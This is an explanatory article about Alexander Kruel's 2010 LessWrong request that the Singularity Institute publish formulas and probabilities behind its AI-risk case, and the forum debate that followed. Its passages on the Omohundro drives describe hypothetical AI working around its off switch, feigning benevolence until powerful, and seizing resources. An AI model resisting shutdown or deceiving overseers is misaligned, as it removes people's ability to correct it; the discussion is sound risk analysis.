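# Alexander Kruel's 2010 request that the Singularity Institute publish its case on AI risk

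## What did Kruel ask the Singularity Institute to publish, and why?

On 1 November 2010 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the internet forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) to publish the reasoning behind its choice of cause. The SIAI, a small non-profit, held that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and it put research into safe AI ahead of every other cause. Kruel wanted to see the calculation behind that ranking, with actual numbers. His post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), received 225 comments.

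The "singularity" in the institute's name comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer who predicted in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young AI researcher, took up the idea and helped to set up the institute in 2000, according to the magazine Maisonneuve (2010). Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning, so Kruel's audience there included the institute's staff and donors. By 2010 Michael Vassar was running the institute while Yudkowsky wrote a book. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

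In 2010 the Singularity Institute had published few papers. That December, a former visiting fellow wrote in an appeal for donations, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), that the institute was "finally starting to get its paper-writing machinery into gear". Two months later the institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it was still laying the groundwork for a project to build a safe AI. In 2010 its case on AI risk was mainly in blog posts, chiefly Yudkowsky's long series of essays known as the Sequences and his written debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

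Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The institute called an advanced AI "friendly" if its goals were reliably good for humans and "unfriendly" otherwise, so an AI indifferent to people counted as unfriendly. A hard takeoff, which the forum also called "foom", is an AI's rapid rise from roughly human level to far beyond it by improving its own design. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

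### The August exchange with Yudkowsky

Kruel had read about these ideas for years before he criticised them. In the comments on a later post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), he dated his first criticism to the "Roko incident", a quarrel in the summer of 2010 over Yudkowsky's deletion of a forum post. That August he published *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010).

He complained there that the institute's estimates seemed to rest only on one another. In German, he wrote, one would call it a castle in the air. Consistent claims can still be fiction if no observation or experiment supports them, and Kruel could find no such support. His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended at length. Even if it was the best interpretation available, Kruel argued, it would be rash to base further predictions on it without fresh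 evidence, and he thought the institute was doing just that with superhuman AI. No third party had examined the reasoning and there was no peer review, he wrote, "yet people are willing to donate considerable amounts of money". He also asked why people who knew the field, such as Vinge, Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, were not raising the alarm.

Yudkowsky answered point by point, and his main objection was that Kruel had not read enough to judge. He wrote in a hurry because he was preparing for the institute's annual conference, and he asked other readers to find the links. To choose a charity, he advised discounting each cause's expected benefit by the probability that its claims are true, then giving everything to the cause with the highest expected benefit per extra dollar. He saw doubt as no reason to suspend judgement, since the probability should already account for it. On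 peer review, he thought Kruel had an unrealistic idea of what it takes to get scientists to read very long arguments, because "there's no prestige payoff for them in it". He also wrote that a hard takeoff was the conclusion of many separate lines of argument, any of which might suffice, rather than a premise of the institute's case. He said Kruel would have known this if he had read the debate with Hanson.

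Yudkowsky was probably right that Kruel had read little of the Sequences. In 2012 Kruel guessed that he had read "maybe 30 posts" out of hundreds. But more reading might not have supplied what the reply left out. A donor needs probabilities to apply Yudkowsky's rule, and Yudkowsky gave none. Kruel asked, "Where are the formulas? What are the variables?" He wanted to see how someone already convinced, preferably someone inside the institute, had used the method to reach a decision. He wrote that if a stranger announced a 75 per cent chance that a particle collider would destroy the world, he would ask how the stranger had arrived at the figure, and a bundle of good arguments would not be enough.

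Later in the thread, Kruel insisted that he knew the arguments and even gave money. He wanted the institute to set out its estimates in one place, so that nobody had to search thousands of posts and comments for them. One of the institute's donors told him that he just wanted a brochure. The remark was unkind but fairly accurate, because the November post largely describes what such a brochure should contain, including mathematics.

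### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

The immediate prompt came from Ben Goertzel, whom nobody could easily dismiss by telling him to read more. He had held the title of Director of Research at the institute and was still one of its advisers. He was building an AGI system called OpenCog, which the institute had helped to fund in 2008. When he wrote about the project on his blog that autumn, readers influenced by the institute filled the comments with hopes that it would fail before it killed everyone. Goertzel (2010) replied on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

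The Scary Idea, as he defined it, is that pressing on towards advanced AGI without a design that is "provably non-dangerous" will very probably bring about the involuntary end of the human race. He accepted that AGI was an existential risk. His quarrel was with "very probably". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, he said, and had found no clear logical argument for the idea anywhere, so he built one himself out of things he had often heard from people around the institute:

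1. A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly. It might ignore people altogether and put their molecules to other uses.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little or no regard for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
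4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design will very probably produce a system with no respect for humans' right to exist.

Together, these premises imply that an advanced AI built without a proof of friendliness will probably take off, and that the result will probably be a superhuman machine whose values leave no room for people. Goertzel granted that the conclusion follows if one accepts the premises.

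He found the first premise "reasonably plausible", though he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection to other minds. He doubted the second, since human values have changed a good deal over history and have survived in many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, though he could not estimate the odds, but very unlikely before a machine had clearly shown the intelligence of a very bright human. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no firm view on the fourth premise, because the answer would depend on features of real AGI systems, which researchers would learn about by building early, limited ones and studying how they behaved.

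He was also sceptical of the proposed remedy, proving that a machine is safe. Such a proof about a machine in the real world depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists may revise, and on a mathematically exact definition of "safe", which nobody had. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

This is a critic's version of the argument, and Goertzel stressed that he was not quoting anyone, so the institute could have disowned it. The first premise proves less than it seems to, because engineers choose designs rather than drawing minds at random. The argument needs the second and fourth premises to show that a design chosen with decent intentions would also go wrong.

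Still, the reconstruction shows why someone might ask for numbers. Two of its steps include the word "probably". If each step has a probability of 70 per cent, the conclusion has a probability of 49 per cent. If each has 95 per cent, the conclusion has about 90. These figures are only an illustration, but the first result would justify worry and the second something close to the Scary Idea, even though the verbal argument is the same in both cases. Goertzel made the point without arithmetic when he wrote that showing that something frightening is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely. Kruel put that sentence at the top of his November post. He had also brought Goertzel's essay to LessWrong's attention, since the forum post that quoted extracts from it, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), ends with thanks to XiXiDu for the pointer.

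### The November request

The surviving text of the request differs somewhat from what readers saw on 1 November. Kruel added at least one footnote during the discussion, and the post now opens with "Major update here", which points readers elsewhere. The August post, which he revised more heavily, opens with the same line. A note dated 6 January 2011 describes the changes to that post as slight improvements that left the conclusions alone. The changes did remove some wording, since Yudkowsky's reply objects to the terms "exponential" and "evolving", which no longer appear in the post. Both posts stayed online when Kruel's long dispute with the institute ended and he deleted or edited many critical entries on his personal blog, as he reported in the comments to *Breaking the vicious cycle* (2014).

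Kruel asked the institute, or anyone else who accepted the Scary Idea, for a paper that would state "concisely and mathematically" the decision procedure behind making friendly AI the top priority. He meant explicit steps and formulas that readers could use to calculate a priority from their own probabilities. He also wanted the writers to give their own subjective probability distributions and show how they had reached those figures rather than others. A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. A distribution spreads the belief over a range of values, so it also shows how unsure the person is. Kruel took the phrase "subjective probability distributions", and in effect the suggestion to use them, from Michael Anissimov, a futurist sympathetic to the institute, who had told critics that July to stop taking the numbers so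 seriously and think in distributions instead.

Kruel made the request slightly less clear in a footnote, where he defined the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI will very probably end the human race. This definition leaves out Goertzel's condition about provable safety. The institute could not have held such a view, since it hoped to see a friendly AGI built. Kruel restored the condition further down, and the paper would have had to put numbers on that conditional claim.

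The post then lists nine uncertainties for the paper to address. On two of these, Kruel wanted a comparison of AI with other existential risks that explained why AI outweighs them, and an analysis of the possible downsides of slowing AI research. Goertzel had argued that AGI could cure diseases and help guard against other dangerous technologies. In an added footnote, Kruel goes further and asks whether too much caution could itself be an existential risk, since a civilisation that tries nothing until someone has proved it safe may still be defenceless when a natural disaster arrives.

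Four more questions are about the machines. Kruel asked how likely a gradual, controllable development is compared with an intelligence explosion. The pace matters because a slow rise would leave time to learn from small mistakes. He also asked how likely an unfriendly AI is compared with a friendly one or an "abulic" one. Abulia is a loss of the ability to decide or act independently, a possibility missing from Goertzel's first premise. Most possible minds may be unfriendly in the sense of not caring about people, but many of them might do little. Kruel later gave the example of a machine with the goal of maximising paperclips and no instruction about how fast. It could wait for paperclips to turn up by chance without being irrational.

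The third question is whether intelligence alone is dangerous. In August Kruel had asked how an AI shut inside a computer could do the damage the institute feared if advanced nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) did not already exist. The last of the four questions is whether anyone can build a provably non-dangerous AGI at all. If no one can, that alone could ruin the institute's ranking, because even a huge risk is a poor target for donations if the proposed solution cannot work.

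In two items, Kruel asked the institute to explain why the overwhelming majority of AI scientists did not share its view, and why some people who knew its arguments still rejected them. He cited no survey showing that most AI scientists disagreed, and many of them had presumably never encountered the argument, so their dissent is weak evidence either way. The second group is more awkward for the institute. In it he named Hanson, Goertzel, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Greg Egan.

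Bostrom is an odd fit for that group. When a reader asked for evidence of his disagreement, another recalled that he put the chance of AI by 2100 at about 50 per cent and, if AI came, the chance of existential catastrophe at about 20 per cent. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 10 per cent, which is well short of the Scary Idea, yet the same commenter concluded that Bostrom considered AI the most likely of the known existential risks. A list of who accepts the idea and who does not omits such differences, which is a fair argument for providing the numbers Kruel requested.

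The ninth item asks what the Fermi paradox, the absence of any visible trace of other civilisations, implies about AI compared with other dangers.

Besides the nine, Kruel wanted a formal summary of what the institute expected AGI researchers to do, and why they should listen. Goertzel had already concluded that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should stop practical work on AGI, stop publishing theory about how to build it, and look for a provably safe design instead. Kruel thought the institute should make such a large request openly and give its reasons. He explained in the thread that he had in mind readers like Goertzel, who had seen the available material, remained sceptical, and did not know what the institute wanted from them. His post linked to the institute's recent overview of its position, but he considered the overview an introduction for people who had never thought about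 AI risk.

He offered two models: Hanson's estimate for the simulation argument, and an evaluation by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok of how much it matters to be able to deflect asteroids. The simulation argument is Bostrom's argument that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors, then most minds like ours are simulated. Kruel valued Hanson's piece because Hanson showed how he reached his estimate, on a question about as exotic as superhuman AI. Cowen and Tabarrok gave reasons for the importance they attached to preventing a rare catastrophe, and a defence of the institute's priorities would have to do the same for AI.

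Estimating the chance of a hard takeoff is more like the simulation argument than like estimating asteroid risk. Past craters and telescope surveys give some idea of how often large asteroids strike, so an estimate of that danger can start from a frequency. Nobody has a frequency for hard takeoffs, so the inputs are one person's judgement, as they are in the simulation argument.

Kruel did not think it wrong to state such judgements and revise them as evidence came in. He also accepted that the institute explained well enough why it existed and deserved money. But he objected that it announced a high likelihood of humanity's demise without giving outsiders a way to check the figure: "One cannot reassess the estimations without the necessary variables and formulas." Without that information, he thought the institute's ideas could serve as a call for caution, but he did not find them compelling.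 He later clarified that he wanted only formulas people could fill in themselves, not probabilities fit for academic peer review.

A calculation in Kruel's 2012 post illustrates what he wanted. Suppose unfriendly AI has a 60 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and some other danger has a 10 per cent chance of causing an equally bad loss. If *A* is the chance of solving the friendly AI problem and *B* the chance of solving the other one, work on AI comes out ahead only if 0.6 × *A* is greater than 0.1 × *B*, which means that *A* must be more than a sixth of *B*. A donor who thinks success with friendly AI is half as likely as success with the other problem should therefore fund the AI work, but one who thinks it is a tenth as likely should fund the other cause, even if they agree with the institute about all the dangers.

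## Did respondents think such a paper could or should be written?

Michael Vassar, the institute's president, commented on *What I would like the SIAI to publish* that in his professional opinion "such a paper wouldn't be useful". He based this on long experience and on a psychological model of human rationality, which he did not describe. Presumably he meant that people who reject the institute's view rarely change their minds because of a calculation. He was still happy for Kruel to try, and thought the attempt would serve the institute's purposes as well as Kruel's own, provided that Kruel did the analysis honestly and revised it when LessWrong readers criticised it.

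Kruel declined because he considered his education "completely insufficient", though he thought he might manage it in a few years. He had also asked which probabilities the institute's staff believed and how they had arrived at them, which an outsider could not report even if he could write a formula. Kruel did set out the case in numbered premises in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, but he wrote as an opponent. He called the case "strongly conjunctive", meaning that it fails unless many separate claims are all true.

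Carl Shulman, also of the institute, was more obliging. He wrote that he had a lot to do but would try to write up his "own motivating Fermi calculations" if he got the chance soon. A Fermi calculation is a rough estimate that combines a few guessed quantities. The word "motivating" suggests that Shulman already had some figures in mind and that they had influenced his choice of work, which is close to what Kruel wanted to see.

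Several readers wanted the analysis and had ideas about its form. A commenter called mindviews reported that members of LessWrong meetups in southern California had begun a fault tree of existential risks, with most of the detail on unfriendly AI. A fault tree traces a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Users could put their own probabilities or pooled expert estimates on the branches and compare AI with other dangers. Emile suggested mapping the disagreement with debate software that listed people on one side and questions on the other, such as how likely a human-level AI is to "go FOOM". Jordan asked for more inputs, including the chances that friendly AI is possible at all and that anyone achieves it before someone else builds an AGI.

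One respondent, steven0461, objected by asking "Publish instead of doing what?", and nobody answered. The question is fair, because a paper covering Kruel's nine uncertainties would have taken a small staff away from other work for a long time. How strong the objection is depends on how much Kruel was asking for, which became clearer as the discussion went on.

### The existing writings and the new overview

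Kutta asked whether Kruel objected only to how the institute presented its material or thought that some arguments were missing. Kutta wrote that Yudkowsky's essays and the debate with Hanson had repeatedly covered every point on the list except the Fermi paradox.

Kruel repeated his August complaint that the case was scattered over too many posts, and this time he used the word "brochure" himself. He thought experts and educated laymen should first get a summary with a method for making their own estimates. If different assumptions or values led them to a different result from the institute's, the institute could send them to the longer material. Kutta accepted this and said an overhaul would be welcome, but insisted that Yudkowsky's views were better organised than Kruel made them sound. Kutta was probably right that the topics had all come up somewhere, but an essay can discuss the speed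 of an intelligence explosion at length without giving the reader a number, or a way to combine that number with others.

Kutta also asked what the Fermi paradox had to do with AI. Kruel thought it offered the only evidence anyone could examine without building an AGI. If life is not rare, he argued, some other civilisation should have left visible traces by now, and an AI that converts everything it reaches into paperclips should leave especially large ones. Astronomers see no such traces, so he thought unfriendly AI might not be the greatest danger. This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because a civilisation with friendly AI might spread just as visibly, and the lack of traces may only mean that civilisations are rare.

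Another reader, multifoliaterose, praised the post and recommended the institute's new overview, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010). In it, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues argue that the danger is indifference rather than malice, since an AI may have other uses for the energy and materials that people need to survive. An unsafe AI might also imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. They write that an intelligence explosion could speed up because each improvement makes AIs better at finding the next one, but could slow down because the easiest improvements come first. They admit that the rate is hard to estimate but give reasons for expecting a high one. For instance, by the time someone writes the software for a powerful AI, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it.

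Yudkowsky and colleagues put no probability on any of these steps and do not rank AI against other dangers. They write that nobody can be confident of human-level AI within the next few decades and that nobody can rule it out, so it seems best to allow for the possibility. In the overview, they list models of AI risk among the research programmes the institute hoped to start, and add that the institute was too small to do all the necessary work itself. They also invite outsiders to send in cost-benefit analyses. The institute therefore had no objection in principle to the kind of work Kruel wanted, but had not done it in this paper.

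Kruel already knew the overview. He told multifoliaterose that most people would first ask why they should worry about AGI when there are challenges like climate change, and that the institute needed an analysis of risks and benefits to answer them. He also complained that a page on the institute's website invoked Bayes, whose theorem is a rule for revising probabilities from evidence, but gave readers no way to work out their own probabilities. multifoliaterose agreed that the overview was "by no means sufficient" and had meant only that it was a step in the right direction.

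### What Kruel meant by mathematics

jimrandomh challenged the paper's feasibility most directly, telling Kruel that anyone who wanted probabilities backed by mathematics would be disappointed, because the only ones available came from human intuition. One could divide the question into small pieces, guess a probability for each and combine them, jimrandomh wrote, but the guesses would be good only to an order of magnitude, because there would be no data on the pieces until AGI had either destroyed humanity or turned out not to. jimrandomh thought this was why the institute gave no numbers, since rough figures would only give people who had already made up their minds "something to attack".

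Kruel replied that he was asking only for formulas that people could fill in with their own intuitive values, not "defensible probabilities that would withstand academic peer review". He also wanted to be able to distinguish the risk from AI from other risks, such as global warming or grey goo (runaway self-copying nanomachines). He pointed out that many existential risks have no reliable numbers, yet people can tell them apart by reasoning from established premises. Otherwise, he said, they would have to worry just as much about occultists trying to summon supernatural powers.

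Kruel's clarification makes his request much smaller than it first appears. The main task is to say which events would have to happen, how their probabilities combine, and what to compare the result with. None of that requires data about machines that do not exist. Kruel had also asked for the institute's own numbers and did not withdraw that request, but he would apparently have accepted honest guesses. The post's call for "sober calculations" makes it easy to read as a demand that the institute prove how dangerous AI is, and jimrandomh read it roughly that way. He was right that the data were missing, but Kruel was not asking for a paper that needed them. The narrower request also partly answers steven0461, since writing a page of formulas takes less work than defending every number in them.

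The institute's circle also seems unlikely to have avoided numbers for fear of attack. In the top-scoring direct reply to the post, komponisto supplied the Anissimov remark that Kruel had shortened. In the full version, Anissimov praises experts who make estimates that others can record, check and update, and urges futurists to "stick your neck out". He had learned to value such estimates while working on The Uncertain Future, a web tool the institute developed mainly in the summer of 2008 and announced in December 2009.

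The tool did almost exactly what Kruel wanted, but for only one part of the problem. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) explain in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* that users enter a probability distribution for each of several questions, such as how much computing power it would take to model a brain, how long computer chips will keep improving at their historical rate, and whether a nuclear war will interrupt progress. Experts' opinions appear beside the questions for users who would rather defer to them. The program then combines the answers into a distribution over the dates when human-level AI might arrive. Many users found that the future they had considered most likely had less than half of the total probability. The model stops once AI arrives, so it doesn't estimate whether the AI would be dangerous or whether a donor should care more about it than about something else. Still,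 the tool is good evidence that the institute's staff could have built the kind of calculator Kruel described.

David Gerard doubted the value of the numbers that go into such a calculator. He imagined someone announcing a probability for friendly AI, or for antigravity, and citing further probabilities for the components. The person says the figures come from "Bayesian probability calculations" but falls silent when asked to show the working. Gerard wrote that a number out of thin air is still a number out of thin air after someone has run it through a formula. He meant this as support for Kruel, and began his comment with "+1". But it also counts against Kruel's remedy, because a reader who fills in the variables by intuition is also using numbers out of thin air.

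The developers had already replied to this sort of objection in The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They wrote that people can refuse to state probabilities, but that it is much harder to avoid having them. A pedestrian who looks left and right for cars but not up for falling anvils is treating cars as the likelier danger, without any statistics on anvils. The developers also argued that breaking an estimate into parts lets two people see exactly where they disagree. They admitted that people who make up probabilities tend to be overconfident and that a figure they have just seen, even a random one, pulls their guesses towards it, and they advised users to widen their distributions.

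### A calculation with Bostrom's figures

Bostrom's estimates help to test these claims. Shulman recalled them in the thread as 50 per cent for AI by 2100 and 20 per cent for catastrophe given AI, or 10 per cent overall. The table shows how the overall figure changes with lower or higher values for either estimate, which are only illustrative.

| Chance of AI by 2100 | Overall risk if catastrophe given AI is 5% | Overall risk if it is 20% | Overall risk if it is 80% |
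|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 18% | 72% |

The highest result is almost 58 times the lowest, so Gerard is right that multiplying the guesses has not made them any better. But it does show which guess matters more. If someone starts from Bostrom's figures, becoming certain that AI will arrive by 2100 only doubles their estimate of the risk, to 20 per cent, while becoming certain that AI would be catastrophic raises it to 50 per cent. People who disagree about the danger of AI should therefore spend less time arguing about when it will arrive and more about what happens afterwards, which the institute's tool left out.

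The arithmetic also helps with the Scary Idea, which is a claim about AGI built *without* a proof of friendliness. Bostrom's 20 per cent covers all the ways AI might arrive, including safe ones. Suppose that a proof removes the danger entirely and that AGI without one has a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 20 per cent only if the chance that AGI arrives without a proof is about 22 per cent. So a believer in the Scary Idea could accept Bostrom's figure only if they were rather optimistic that someone will find a proof in time. A reader could easily miss this in a verbal argument, but the arithmetic shows it even if the inputs are inaccurate.

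Ben Goertzel, whose essay had prompted the request, said in the discussion that he would like to see the write-up, but he predicted that it would disappoint the institute. He expected the probability distribution for the conclusion to be so broad, given what anyone knew about the premises, that it would support hardly any confident statement. In his view, people could not say that AGI without a provably friendly design would almost certainly turn out badly, or that it almost certainly would not. He thought the exercise would "reaffirm common sense" and justify neither the Scary Idea nor complacency.

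A calculation from two months later, in January 2011, supports him on the breadth. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2011) multiplied three probabilities: that human-level AI arrives within a hundred years, that it then rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, and that this transforms the world beyond recognition. He gave each a range he thought a reasonable person might defend. The product ran from 0.2 per cent to just over 70 per cent, or from about 1 to 50 per cent with more moderate ranges. Nielsen was estimating the chance of a transformation, which need not be a catastrophe, so an estimate of the danger would need at least one more uncertain factor.

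One of Nielsen's readers also pointed out that if the last step is split in two and each half gets the original range of 0.2 to 0.9, the range for the whole step becomes 0.04 to 0.81, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen replied that the split makes no difference mathematically. That is true if people adjust their estimates for the smaller steps, but people who fill in each blank with a cautious middling number will not. Whoever writes the formula can therefore influence the answer by choosing the number of blanks, even when readers supply all the values.

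A broad result can still guide a decision. Suppose a reader cannot choose between 10 and 90 per cent for the arrival of AI, or between 5 and 35 per cent for catastrophe if it arrives. The four possible products range from 0.5 to 31.5 per cent. If the reader considers them equally likely, their average is 10 per cent, the same as with Bostrom's figures. For someone who has to decide now where to donate, that average is the number to use, however wide the spread.

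The calculation assumes that the two doubts are unrelated. If AI is easy to build, it may come before anyone has learned to make it safe, so the high values may belong together and the low values together. In that case the average is 16 per cent. If the high value of each goes with the low value of the other, the average is 4 per cent. The developers of The Uncertain Future acknowledged that their own model wrongly treated users' uncertainties as independent. A paper of the kind Kruel wanted would have had to deal with this problem too.

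Shulman agreed with both of Goertzel's predictions but thought another question was more relevant: if Goertzel's design turned out, to the surprise of nearly everyone in AI, to be close to producing an "artificial toddler", would that raise or lower the chance of an acceptable long-term outcome for the world, counting benefits as well as risks? Deciding whether to go ahead requires knowing only the direction of the effect, and a very uncertain estimate may be enough for that.

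A side argument showed why the calculation has to include the benefits. The commenter nick012000 argued that a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone is morally the same as certainly killing 6.5 million people. ArisKatsaris replied that if starting the AI also had a 0.2 per cent chance of saving everyone, refusing to start it would be wrong by the same arithmetic. Nick Tarleton objected that this does not hold if extra work could improve the odds first. Shulman answered that when every option carries some existential risk, including doing nothing, all one can do is pick the option with the lowest risk. Bostrom's 10 per cent is not enough to identify that option, because it is a single estimate of how things will go. A donor or an AGI researcher would also need an estimate of how much the risk would change if they acted differently.

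## What argument did readers offer instead, and did it answer Kruel's doubts?

Nobody in the thread wrote the paper, but a reader called pjeby set out the argument in a single comment. Kruel had asked what he, Goertzel, Hanson and Egan had all failed to read or understand. pjeby replied that the case was short, and that most people reject one of its premises because of "cognitive biases that are hard to overcome". His reply scored 39 points, more than any other comment on *What I would like the SIAI to publish* and three more than the post itself. He said he had no association with the institute, and he had many doubts about whether friendly AI was feasible.

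His argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AI that is at least as intelligent as a human and able to improve itself will do so if that helps it reach its goals.
2. The improved AI has the same reason to improve itself again, so it will become far more intelligent than any person.
3. People are bad at predicting minds that differ from their own, and they cannot control what they cannot predict.
4. Greater intelligence brings greater power over the physical world, whether through manipulating people, inventing technology or using resources more efficiently.
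5. An AI cares only about what its programmers put into it, on purpose or by accident.

pjeby concluded, as the institute's overview had, that indifference is enough to kill. His comparison was with people, who step on ants because they are busy with something else.

He thought self-improvement could begin without superhuman insight. An AI as capable as a good human programmer would be enough if it ran faster and had plenty of computing power. Programs could already beat people at narrow tasks such as chess, and such an AI could write more programs like them. He also argued that people value a great many separate things, and that the principles they use to summarize these values leave out the detail. For example, nobody could feed Aristotle's rules for drama into a computer and get back plays that audiences would enjoy.

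The weakest step in pjeby's argument is the one from prediction to control. Another reader, timtyler, pointed out that people cannot predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue but can still turn it off. Deep Blue can do nothing except play chess, so pjeby's argument depends heavily on its premise about power. His summary is still better than Goertzel's reconstruction in one respect, because it explains why a design chosen with good intentions might go wrong and does not rely on minds picked at random. But it contains no probabilities, so it did not provide what Kruel had asked for.

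### Were the sceptics biased?

Goertzel found it ironic that pjeby blamed bias for Hanson's disagreement, since Hanson ran a blog called Overcoming Bias. He thought it more plausible that emotion had warped many believers' judgement, and mentioned fear of the unknown and the pleasure of belonging to a group "that thinks it understands the world better than everyone else". pjeby answered that knowing about biases does almost nothing to remove them, and admitted that his own judgement could in principle be affected too. If bias could affect either side, accusations of bias don't show which side is right.

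pjeby also had a more specific complaint. In his view, Hanson had never engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments in their debate and had only attacked Yudkowsky or pointed to other things that had happened differently. JamesAndrix recalled that Yudkowsky had asked Hanson for a breakdown of his probabilities and did not think Hanson had supplied one. If he remembered correctly, the institute's best-known writer had once asked a critic for much the same thing that Kruel was now asking of the institute.

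Readers also had ordinary reasons to disagree. One commenter, whose name no longer appears on the page, wrote that later rounds of self-improvement might be less effective than the first, and that even the first might not achieve much. nhamann asked how intelligent an AI would have to be before it took off, and thought nobody could say whether the threshold was below, at, or well above human level, because intelligence was "still largely a black box".

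pjeby called the threshold "fairly irrelevant", since a human-level AI becomes superhuman as soon as someone runs it on a faster computer. nhamann replied that it mattered a great deal to whether Goertzel should stop building OpenCog. If takeoff needs dozens of times human intelligence, OpenCog had about as much chance of it as the Wright brothers had of building a Boeing 777. pjeby said that this was not the question he had been discussing. But it was one of Kruel's questions, since he wanted to know what the institute expected of people like Goertzel.

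Goertzel was closer to pjeby on takeoff than the quarrel suggests. He strongly suspected that a hard takeoff was extremely likely once an AGI could match a smart human computer scientist, unless its builders had given it goals that worked against such a takeoff. But he didn't think that he or anyone else had a compelling argument for this, and he expected one only after experiments with more limited systems.

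### Does progress speed up after the first AGI?

jimrandomh reduced the takeoff dispute to one claim: most of the difficulty of AGI lies before the first working version, and things get much easier afterwards. He thought this fitted the history of invention, in which the first prototype is a landmark and progress then speeds up. In his view, AGI researchers found it hard to believe because they faced the difficulties every day. They imagined a huge, well-funded effort like the Manhattan Project, which could afford to spend a lot on safety. He was more worried about "a few guys in a basement" who find the last necessary insight and have no such resources.

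rwallace disputed the history. First prototypes achieve little, he wrote, and a great deal of work has to follow, even for machine tools and computers, which people use to make the next generation of the same machines. Shulman agreed, although he worked for the institute. He added that prototypes often come decades before a technology has much effect, because it has to wait for supporting technologies and many small improvements.

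This removes jimrandomh's historical support, but a takeoff could still happen because an AI, unlike an aeroplane, could help design its successors. JamesAndrix pointed out that a prototype as capable as a human genius would make researchers cheap, so people could put far more effort into the remaining problems.

The dispute depends on whether each improvement increases the AI's speed by more than it increases the work needed for the next one. Suppose, for illustration, that the first improvement to a human-level AI takes a year, and each later one needs 50 per cent more work than the one before. If every improvement doubles the AI's working speed, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven, and even an endless series would take only four years in total. If every improvement adds only 25 per cent to the speed, the second takes more than 14 months and the third more than 17.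 The AI keeps improving itself in both cases, as pjeby said it would, but only the first case is a hard takeoff. His premises do not establish which case is more likely.

Perplexed thought the institute needed to prove much less. He argued that research on friendly AI is useful if unfriendly AI might be dangerous, and urgent if a hard takeoff has a probability above about 2 per cent. Jordan added the condition that there must be no better way to make a takeoff go well. To meet it, the institute would have to compare its work with the alternatives, which is part of what Kruel wanted.

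### Why would an AI do anything it was not told to do?

Kruel agreed with almost all of pjeby's summary but doubted the premise about motive. He argued that an intelligent machine can act in countless ways, so it needs an incentive to choose one. He could not see why people would have to make an AI care about not harming humans, but would not have to make it care about improving itself or filling the universe with paperclips. He expected an AI to do nothing unless someone had carefully built in an incentive.

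Nick Tarleton and Shulman referred Kruel to Steve Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives". wedrifid gave the main idea in the thread, which was that self-improvement is useful for achieving almost any goal, so an AI need not be told to pursue it. PeterisP applied the same reasoning to an off switch. Even without fearing death, an AI seeking a cancer cure could work out that being turned off would delay the cure, and would then treat the switch as a fault to work around.

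This is a good answer if the AI has a goal it can always pursue further and makes plans to achieve it, but it is less convincing if the AI completes a task and then waits. Perplexed noticed that Kruel was thinking of an AI told to "Do this, then display a prompt when finished", while his critics were thinking of one told to maximise some quantity for as long as it exists.

Kruel eventually accepted most of this. He wrote that he could not disagree with Omohundro's paper given its definition of an AI, and that his own definition of AGI was considerably weaker. He still believed that researchers would build many weaker systems first and learn from them how to make the dangerous kind safe. Vladimir Nesov said he had thought so too for about a year and a half, but had changed his mind because someone could learn how to build a powerful AGI without getting "the slightest clue about how to define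 Friendly goal". That is possible, but Nesov gave no reason to think it likely, and Goertzel's whole approach depended on it being unlikely.

### Could the builders set limits?

Kruel also found it implausible that people would solve the hard problem of self-improvement and then fail at the easy one of telling the machine when to stop. To get better at making paperclips, he argued, an AI needs an exact standard for judging its results. Someone who can write that standard can also tell it to make ten paperclips and use only certain resources.

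WrongBot replied with the example of a machine told to make only 100 paperclips. Its actual instruction is to ensure that the universe contains 100 more paperclips than when it started. It can always become a little more certain of this, so it replaces the solar system with defences around the paperclips and sends out probes to destroy anything that might threaten them. Kruel called this the best "scary reply" he had received.

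The example shows that limiting a machine's output does not limit its effort, but it does not show that limiting effort is impossible. timtyler suggested also giving the machine a small energy budget and telling it not to worry too much if it failed. Rain doubted that anyone would pay for such a modest machine, because people apply for grants to dominate the stock market, defend the nation or cure death. Rain's point is the more serious problem for Kruel, since a builder who knows how to set a limit may have good commercial or military reasons not to.

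Kruel also argued that faulty software usually fails to do its job, so a badly programmed AI would probably be useless rather than dangerous. sfb answered that all the faulty software people use works well enough for them to keep using it. A buffer overflow, a common kind of security hole, can remain for years in a program that does everything its owners want.

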